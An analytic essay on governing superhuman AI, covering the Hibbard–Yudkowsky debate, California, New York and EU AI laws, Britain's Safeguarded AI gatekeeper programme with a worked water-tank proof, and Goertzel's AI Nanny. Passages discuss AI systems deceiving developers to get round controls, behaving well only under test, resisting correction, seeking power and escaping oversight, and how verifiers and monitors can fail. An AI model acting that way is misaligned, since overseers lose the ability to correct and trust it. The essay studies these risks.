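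Yudkowsky replied that quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions would satisfy the rule, and that the AI would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with them. Hibbard answered on 30 May that any intelligent machine would come to connect happiness with family, freedom, food and meaningful work. He argued that a baby loves its mother at first for her warmth, milk and smiles, and that those simple values grow into a much richer attachment. He later added that a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a doll.

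In a June 2006 email, Yudkowsky argued that better perception would not help. The programmers train the AI on examples of happy and unhappy faces, and it learns some rule that fits them. During training, nobody marks a galaxy full of molecular smiles as a mistake, because the AI cannot yet make one. Once it can, it follows the rule it learned, because it has no separate record of what its programmers intended.

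That month Hibbard (2006) disowned the method of fixing an AI's values by supervised training. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he admitted a different fault, that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, but he still rejected the argument about smiling faces. If Congress had enacted his draft in 2003, the law would have required every powerful AI to have the fault that he did not admit until 2012.

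Hibbard had called the draft an initial attempt that professionals would have to refine. Legislatures can amend a bad law, but an amendment comes too late if developers have already built a superintelligence under that law. This supports Yudkowsky's view that governments should not prescribe a design, but Hibbard's inspectors and licences could enforce a different standard.

### Selfish owners and ignorant voters

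In his first reply, on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky had denied that there was anything to fight over. He argued that giving an AI any values at all would require a deep understanding of morality, and he found it hard to believe that someone with that understanding would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. Anyone without it would fail to get the AI they wanted and might destroy the world by accident, so rivals who fought over the AI's values would be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

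The argument assumes that people skilled enough to control an AI will also be good, and history offers little support for this. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard said he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned them accurately and used them to dominate everyone else for its masters' benefit. A reader replied that this might not be so bad. Even if the masters gave the rest of humanity only 0.001 per cent of the AI's resources, the outcome would be 100,000 times worse than with a friendly AI, which the reader thought negligible compared with the difference between a friendly AI and an unfriendly one. That may be true of wealth, but the people receiving the 0.001 per cent would have no means of objecting if their masters took it away.

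Yudkowsky also doubted that government employees could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe. Hibbard answered that officials already did this for nuclear plants. The comparison only partly supports his case, because engineers know how a reactor works, while the developers of today's AI often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. His stronger argument is that governments can hire experts, as they did for the Manhattan Project.

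The exchange became bitter when Yudkowsky wrote that "Democracy has known bugs" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. He accused the institute of contempt for ordinary people, which reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked whether the institute meant to take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone but a government would enforce its design. The charge of contempt fairly describes Yudkowsky's tone, but it doesn't answer his argument, because voters can decide badly even when they have every right to decide.

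Hibbard's forecast about ownership has held up best. A few wealthy companies train the leading models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and decide how those models should behave. Yudkowsky was right that people with enough computing power could build AI without understanding it. But he was too quick to conclude that they could never make it serve them, because companies train models to behave well enough to sell. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets show that this control is unreliable, but nobody has tested either man's prediction on a superintelligence.

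Hibbard also counted on years or even decades passing between the first intelligent machines and a rapid rise to superintelligence, during which frightened voters would demand regulation. If Amodei is right about the speed of progress since the summer of 2026, that interval may be much shorter.

### What elected governments have done

California came closest to Hibbard's idea with the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047), which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. It required a developer to write a safety plan before training began and to be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million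 of damage from attacks on infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could sue. But no official had to approve a release, so the developer would assess its own model first, and a court might later disagree with that assessment.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

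The complaint about settings makes sense for AI that screens job applicants, but not much for superhuman AI, which could be dangerous wherever its developer first switched it on. The objection about size is stronger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Any fixed threshold will therefore eventually miss some dangerous systems. As chips improve, it will also catch harmless ones, as Hibbard's would today.

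Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature based a new law, SB 53, on their report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provisions require certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

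The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the approach as "very light-touch". Each large developer must write and follow its own framework, but the law doesn't set a level of safety that the framework has to achieve. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million a year. Developers must also report certain incidents, including when a model deceives them to get round their controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. This comes close to regulating what an AI is trying to do, but it only requires the developer to report the deception.

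Hibbard's views had moved in the same direction. His book argues that AI designers act as agents for all of humanity, whether or not they know it, and that the public needs to see their work to prevent corruption. His list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, contains a decade of articles and letters calling for transparency. But he wanted companies to reveal what their AI was for, whereas SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic accidents and misuse. A company could comply fully with the law while training its AI to serve its shareholders at everyone else's expense.

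New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

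The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

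A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply with the Act. Under the code, providers should include loss of control among the risks they assess, and consider whether a model tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. Of the four measures, the code comes closest to addressing the AI's values, but it treats bad values as a source of risk and doesn't specify good ones.

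| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it requires | Does it set the AI's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft (2003) | Never enacted | Inspectors' approval of the design | Yes, human happiness |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, and no release at unreasonable risk | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, and keeping to one's own plan | No |
| RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Disclosure, and keeping to one's own plan | No |
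| EU AI Act | In force | Testing and risk reduction, with a regulator's supervision | No, but its code covers harmful tendencies |

None of these measures requires proof of safety or makes developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. Yudkowsky had expected legislators to impose restraints like SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and he thought such restraints useless. In general, though, legislators left the technical choices to developers. This avoided the mistake in Hibbard's draft, but it also left owners to choose their AI's values, which was the problem he had set out to solve. The American laws may not last, because the federal government has tried to override state regulation of AI.

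### People outside the electorate

California, New York and the European Union together have about 510 million inhabitants, or 6 per cent of humanity, but their laws also affect people elsewhere. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, and many leading developers have their headquarters in California. Newsom spoke of shaping policy "beyond our borders" when he signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. However, a developer can stay out of a market if compliance would be too expensive, and a foreign government building AI for its army doesn't need European customers.

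Hibbard called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem". He hoped the problem would shrink because "non-democracies are gradually disappearing", but democracy has retreated in many countries since 2003, and China has become the main rival of the United States in AI. He also expected the democracies to win any race, because they were richer and illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff. He put American national output at $10 trillion a year at the time, and could imagine a public project comparable in scale to the defence budget. But a rival superpower does not have to hide from American inspectors, and a race would tempt both sides to cut safety work.

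His remaining answer was treaties, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty could bind states that no single electorate can. But governments would make the decision whether or not anyone had elected them, so a dictator would speak for the people of a dictatorship. If only democracies joined, those people would have no voice and the most worrying rivals would be outside the agreement.

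Hibbard tried to protect outsiders through the AI's values. In his 2014 design, the AI predicts how satisfied each person would be with an outcome, applies a function *f* to each prediction, and averages the results. He chose *f* so that an improvement counts for more for someone who is badly off. An owner who cared only about shareholders could instead weight people by the shares they held.

Suppose three people score one policy 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all score another 0.6. The first policy has the higher plain average, 0.63 to 0.60. If *f* is the square root, the second policy wins by about 0.77 to 0.74. If the first two people each own half the shares, the first policy wins by 0.9 to 0.6, and the third person's score makes no difference.

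The formula would include everyone on earth. But an American legislature would choose *f*, approve the method for predicting satisfaction, and decide when the machine was safe enough to start. Neither the girl in Azerbaijan nor people not yet born would have a vote on those decisions. Hibbard knew that voters could do terrible things to people they excluded, and cited slavery and Nazism as horrors that democracies had produced.

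A reviewer of Hibbard's 2005 paper objected that few ethicists would settle an ethical dispute by taking a vote. Hibbard replied in *Comments 1 rebuttal* that societies settle high-stakes ethical questions politically, and that ethicists should inform the process. This is a good defence of democracy against rule by experts, but it does not give one country's voters authority over people elsewhere. Those voters may still be entitled to stop their own companies from endangering people abroad. Citizens' assemblies could include some people from other countries, but no elected government answers to all of humanity. A national law therefore has a better claim to legitimacy when it restrains a dangerous project than when it authorises one, because a project that goes wrong would harm people who never had a say.

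## Public funding for provable safety without a ban

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed that the American government pay for research into friendly AI without banning any AI projects. He expected that rival governments would press ahead with dangerous projects and that officials would be unable to find people who broke a law against them, both of which would limit the law's usefulness.

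He took the goal from the Singularity Institute and agreed that the world would not give up AI. But he thought the institute wanted governments to stay out, while he believed friendly AI needed public money to get ahead of less friendly versions.

### The case against a ban

McGinnis started from the premise that governments want better weapons than their rivals, and that better weapons increasingly depend on computing. American forces had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. He argued that hostile states would have more reason to develop AI if the United States gave it up. He expected a treaty to fail for the same reasons nuclear disarmament had failed with Iran and North Korea.

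McGinnis also thought AI would be much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes large facilities and a few known technologies, but there are many routes to AI, and he believed that a college, or even someone in a garage, could do the research. A government would therefore struggle to enforce a ban on its own citizens, let alone on other states. Bill Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath, and that nobody could tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

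McGinnis's case for funding depends on friendly AI being achievable. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that the urge to seize power came from evolution and that an AI need not share it. He thought an AI was more likely to be indifferent to people, and that this would be easier to fix because programmers could make it weigh human values. A friendly AI with a head start could help guard against unfriendly ones. It could also analyse new technologies quickly enough for governments to make sensible decisions about them.

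McGinnis did not think officials knew enough to write rules for a friendly AI project, or to define the finished product clearly enough to offer a prize for it. He wanted panels of computer and cognitive scientists to choose among research proposals, as panels do for medical research at the US National Institutes of Health. Funding would start small and grow if the programme worked.

The military premise is still strong, but it counts mainly against giving up AI altogether. A country could require safety tests for the AI that companies sell and exempt its armed forces. The tests would then miss some of the most dangerous systems, but they would not give an enemy a military advantage.

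The idea of AI being built in a garage is out of date, because companies now train the leading models in huge data centres that inspectors could find. States would still have to agree on a limit and a way to check it. Control becomes much harder once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because other people can then copy the model and run it themselves. The British House of Commons's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such models are difficult to control after release and that Chinese developers are producing more of them. McGinnis's point about enforcement therefore still applies to copies of a finished model, but it supports checking the model before release, which is the kind of rule he opposed.

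McGinnis also dismissed the risk of an indifferent AI too quickly, since developers train a modern AI and cannot simply program values into it. He allowed that a will to power might emerge by accident, but he offered no method for preventing this and left the choice of methods to the reviewers.

A subsidy does not delay development, so it avoids the objection that people will die waiting for a proof. But it also imposes no requirements on developers, so it can prevent a catastrophe only if the funded researchers stay ahead of everyone else or other developers adopt their methods. McGinnis relied on the researchers staying ahead, but a modest programme could hardly do so against companies that spend billions. Adoption is more realistic, but it depends on the safe methods being cheap or on a later law requiring them.

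### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs the nearest real attempt, a £59 million programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. Work began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA gives its programme directors wide freedom to change course, so one person has had much of the power that McGinnis wanted to give to panels.

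In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann describes its original aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second, which McGinnis did not share, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI's proposed actions before they take effect. The programme itself would forbid nothing, but its founders hoped its success would lead others to adopt such a rule.

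The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine learning, and paid up to five teams to prepare bids for three and a half months. It then cancelled the competition and moved the money to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that most of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen no winner.

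In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for industrial uses and moved the applications part of the programme to cybersecurity. It had originally assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can download an equally dangerous model and run it without one.

Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she turned the programme towards making society harder to attack. Dalrymple's suggestions included a firewall proved secure, to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over private wires now use the internet. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, had set a good precedent. Its engineers fitted real vehicles, including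 a helicopter that could carry a crew, with software they had proved correct. The software held up when expert attackers spent a long time trying to break in.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many studies of how to describe uncertain systems mathematically, some still running. A team working on medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built models of the supply chain and began testing ideas with companies. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break their software.

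The programme may well produce useful tools, but it has set aside its political aim, and more grants to mathematicians would not have achieved it. Public money can also speed up the AI it is supposed to make safe. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on ARIA's free tools, because a proof must cover every case, so it is harder to fake than success on a few software tests. McGinnis might not have minded, since he wanted each grant to advance AI as well as its safeguards, but people who think AI is already advancing too fast have a reason to fund the work more selectively.

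### How a guarantee would work

The gatekeeper belongs to a family of designs that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls "guaranteed safe AI". Each design has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong.

| Part | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model that experts have fully audited, or proved consistent with physics |
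| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of human judges | Formal rules covering everything people might want |
| Verifier | Checks whether the AI meets the specification, according to the model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier can set an upper limit on the probability of a breach, such as one in a million a year, rather than prove that a breach is impossible. People don't have to understand how the AI works inside, provided the verifier can check what it does.

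This arrangement relies on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, and a simple program then checks each step. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. However clever the AI is, it cannot prove something false to a checker that works correctly.

Supporters of provable safety want proof because tests can miss rare faults, and because an AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Supporters also argue from the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade after engineers understood the theory. The comparison supports having a good theory of what one is building, but such a theory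 hardly exists yet for modern AI.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes well beyond anything McGinnis proposed. It calls for programs that carry proofs of their own safety, and chips that will not run any program without one. DNA synthesisers and drones would work in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the most powerful programs will be neural networks, the kind of system behind today's leading AI, because these are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. The law would require the makers of powerful hardware to take part, creating a friendliness-first regime enforced by the chips.

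### A water tank

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank above a row of houses. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 centimetres. The world model makes three assumptions:

- While the valve is open, the level rises by at most 2 centimetres a second.
- While the valve is closed, the level does not rise.
- The sensor's reading is always within 1 centimetre of the true level.

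Once a second, a gatekeeper reads the sensor. It lets the AI have the valve open for the next second only if the reading is 97 or less.

The proof assumes that the level is at most 100 centimetres now. If the reading is above 97, the valve is closed and the level can't rise. If the reading is 97 or less, the true level is at most 98, so after a second with the valve open it is at most 100. Either way, the level is still within the limit a second later. The same reasoning applies to every second after that, so if the tank starts at or below 100 centimetres, it never exceeds 100.

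The proof does not refer to the AI, so it holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, or one that somebody has trained to flood the houses. Because the proof covers every second at once, the risk does not accumulate as it did in Yudkowsky's calculation about self-modification.

But if the valve stuck open, the sensor drifted, or heavy rain fell into the tank, the theorem would no longer describe this tank, though it would still be true. The AI might also flood the houses in a way the model leaves out, such as by persuading an engineer to fit a larger pipe. And a gatekeeper that never opened the valve would satisfy the specification even as the tank ran dry.

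Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe according to the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If each step lasts one second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92 per cent over a day (86,400 seconds) but only about 2 in 100 trillion over a year (31.5 million seconds). A guarantee of 99 per cent for a year would require ε to be less than about one in three billion.

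These figures are too pessimistic for a real tank, since an error in the model doesn't always cause a flood and a sensor that works now will probably work a second later. Still, possible errors in the model bring back Yudkowsky's problem of accumulating risk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should run for a limited period and then pass a new check, and that monitors should hand control to a simple backup when the model's predictions fail. For the tank, an overflow pipe might protect the houses better than a longer proof.

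### Does mathematics rule out a proof?

The tank's safety has a short proof, so Gödel's theorem, which Hibbard cited, does not rule out such proofs in general.

Rice's theorem looks more threatening. It rules out any program that can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever open the valve. We could take any program that never opens the valve and add an instruction to open it when the program finishes. The new program would open the valve only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

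Steve Omohundro answered this objection in a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of his plan. He pointed out that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design a system so that its safety can be proved. A gatekeeper can reject everything else. It will also reject some safe programs, which matters little for a tank but may matter a great deal for superhuman AI, because the most useful systems could be ones nobody knows how to verify.

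*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects doubts of this more practical kind, including Goertzel's about computing power. They rest on intuition about very complex systems, not a theorem, but current technology gives them some support, since nobody has turned a leading language model into readable code with a proof of its behaviour. Checking only the AI's outputs avoids that difficulty, but the safety guarantee then depends almost entirely on the world model.

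### Does the model match the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses a Mars landing to show how little a proof may cover. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the parachute, the Martian wind or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50 to about 40 per cent.

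Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would approve a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful uses stayed below a set limit. The essay argues that predicting the effect of an unknown virus would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google needed years to map a millionth of one human brain.

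A reader replied that this objection applies to the most ambitious version of the proposal, and that a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain listed pathogens without simulating anybody. The reader is right, and such machines would be worth having. But the list would not include a new virus designed by a superhuman AI, which is the case people have in mind when they want proof before anyone builds such an AI.

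Omohundro thinks the physical foundations of safety proofs are secure because physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. That is a fair answer to Goertzel's worry that scientists might revise their physics. But another reader objected that nobody could use those laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements and approximations, and any errors in these carry over into a proof that relies on them.

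Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for anything a person might plausibly do. Second, every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets critics see them. Third, an AI that can take over the world must be able to predict it well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The third reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI might make good predictions in a form that people can't inspect, and it might need to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

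### What counts as harm?

Engineers have no definition of harm as precise as a limit on water level. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. It is also difficult to choose what to compare an outcome with. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose an AI sends the only ambulance to one of two dying patients. Compared with doing nothing, it has harmed nobody, but the other patient's family might reasonably compare its choice with sending the ambulance to their relative.

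A measurable substitute can go wrong when an AI optimises for it. If a specification measures harm by hospital admissions, an AI could meet it by making hospitals harder to enter. A specification learned from people's behaviour may instead capture the wrong goal, because the same behaviour fits many goals. Someone who always takes the stairs may like exercise or be afraid of lifts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data may not settle which goal is the right one.

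A safety proof would also have to describe every system that a program might damage, and there are too many to list. A programmer commenting on the critical essay accepted that software could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But he could not see how anyone would prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests.

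Narrow specifications avoid most of this. Dalrymple and colleagues give as examples a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time. These would make misuse and escape harder. But even a long list of such rules would not amount to friendliness, because an AI could obey them all and still do harm in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

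### Cheap proofs

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that only a few critical systems were formally verified. AI has quickly changed this. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents through consumer subscriptions, built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. He was a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others could do the same. But he found that proof now saved work, because it let him use code that AI had written faster than anyone could have reviewed it.

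Companies are also using AI to write proofs. Alcides Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gave the same results. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, expects AI to make proofs practical for much of the infrastructure AI runs on, though it warns that proofs cannot remove every risk. Both sources support Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction that AI would soon do much of the work of proof.

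Faster proving does not ensure that people prove the right thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, it usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong. In the tank example, "never let the tank overflow" might become the sensible-looking rule "close the valve when the reading reaches 100". If the sensor reads 1 centimetre low and the valve stays open for another second, the water could reach almost 103. A verifier would confirm that the controller obeyed the rule even though the houses might flood.

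The survey also cites an experiment with AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to finish the job safely. Monitoring an AI while it works is the only approach in the survey that developers have demonstrably put into everyday use, and its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead, far short of covering the long-term conduct of a superhuman AI.

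As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI may help produce formal evidence, but that others must be able to inspect it independently. Letting the AI under examination also write the specification would be unwise, because a proof checker will catch a false step in the AI's proof but will not detect a specification that is too easy to satisfy.

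### Who writes the specification?

In the tank example, raising the limit from 100 to 110 centimetres would give the town enough water for a dry summer, but it would also leave less room for error and increase the chance of a flood from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000. Engineers can prove that a controller respects either limit, but they can't prove which limit is right, because that requires weighing the benefit to the people who drink the water against the risk to the people in the houses below, who may not be the same people.

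The same choice has far higher stakes with superhuman AI. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts, on average, to about 8 million deaths among people now alive. Someone with a fatal illness might accept that risk for a cure, while someone who cares mainly about future generations would probably refuse it and wait. They could agree on the facts and the proof and still want different limits in the specification.

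Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this and require the specification to express society's criteria for risk, which they say should ideally come from collective deliberation. They also argue that a written specification helps democracy, because regulators and the public can read it and challenge its assumptions. At present developers make many of these choices during training, where outsiders cannot see them. Rival governments might also check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as they have inspected each other under nuclear treaties, but each would need good evidence that the proof applied to the system the other was actually running.

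Few citizens can read a specification in mathematical logic. If a parliament voted for a sentence in English, experts would have to translate it into logic, and the errors in the survey show how much its meaning could change. One remedy is to publish the formula with concrete cases that show what the system would do in a drought or when only one ambulance is available. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Elected representatives could then debate those cases instead of the notation.

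The British state is paying for better ways to verify specifications before it has decided what a specification for advanced AI should require. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the country had no definitions of acceptable harm and no thresholds for risk. The committee wants the government to set both and answer to Parliament for them. Britain also has no law on the safety of the most advanced AI, and its AI Security Institute depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

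ARIA has invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how groups of people might agree on acceptable risks, including mathematical methods for finding a compromise between their preferences. Before using such methods, somebody must decide whose preferences to include and how much each should count. Hibbard faced the same choice when he picked a formula that favoured the worst off. Like any national law, even a perfect British procedure would leave out most of the people at risk.

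The people who write the specification would have the most power under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. A court can hear an excuse or decide that a law was badly drafted, but a chip that blocks a program can't do either. If the specification contained a mistake, every compliant chip would enforce it until somebody changed the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro propose higher-level rules for this, such as a voting procedure for amendments, but whoever controlled that procedure would decide which powerful programs anyone on earth could run. McGinnis's reviewers would have much less power, because a developer who disliked their idea of safety could build without a grant.

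## Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny and the objection to benevolent rule

Before Tegmark and Omohundro proposed leaving enforcement to chips, Goertzel had suggested leaving it to an AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a machine that would guard the world against dangerous technology for up to 200 years, while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted and how to build it. Goertzel had rejected the "Scary Idea" a year earlier, and he still thought nobody knew how to guarantee that a vastly superhuman AI would stay friendly. But he had come to doubt that people would be safe without supervision in the meantime.

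### What the nanny would do

The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people surpass apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would also control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and offices. Its builders would give it these goals:

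- never change its built-in goals
- avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of goods such as food, water and housing
- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
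- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel meant this as a sketch, and he admitted that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would permanently prevent the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances far beyond human understanding.

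He rested the case on five premises, and pointed out himself that only the last is a value judgement.

1. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology. (Empirical)
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. (Empirical)
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters. (Empirical)
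4. A nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity. (Empirical)
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable. (Value judgement)

Recent events support the premise about damage. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The premise about monitoring applies better to published models than to the huge data centres where companies train new ones. The value judgement fits awkwardly with the plan, because many people would call two hundred years a very long restriction.

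Goertzel disliked the idea too. He called the nanny odious in the way government is, and challenged readers to name a realistic alternative that was less so. One reader replied that the nanny would come too late, because others would build their own AIs while a careful team was working on it, and the nanny might not be the strongest. The Singularity Institute's plan had the same weakness.

### World government and misread goals

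Critics told Goertzel that the nanny would require a world government, and he agreed, "sort of". Either one party would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He thought both were conceivable, and expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders understood the dangers. Leaders now talk about the dangers a great deal, but Ammann judged this year that even a timely agreement on gatekeepers, a far smaller request, had become less likely.

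The remaining option is for one party to install the nanny alone. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green warn in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019) that planning to take over the world with the first advanced AI gives people a motive to militarise AI. A government that expected a rival to install a nanny would have a strong reason to sabotage it or rush out its own.

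Goertzel also considered whether the builders might hide an override that made the nanny obey only them. He answered that anyone who suspected this would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the temptation to hide one. Openness might help, but the threat of torture is a poor safeguard because it works only while the builders are weaker than the people who suspect them, and a working override would make the builders stronger.

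Goertzel admitted that the nanny might misread its goals. Nobody can state those goals precisely, and a nanny that had misunderstood them would resist correction because it must not change them. He proposed instructing it to stay open to suggestions, but saw that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He also asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny had started, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answered only "Oops." He advised people to get a feel for such a system before giving it much power, and insisted on comparing it with the alternatives instead of with perfect safety.

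Goertzel worried too little that the nanny would seek power. Omohundro had argued that AIs would tend to do so, but Goertzel thought this was true only of AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the nanny would have none. But power is useful even without rivals, and the nanny would have orders to stop any technology that threatened its work, which would include a reliable way of switching it off.

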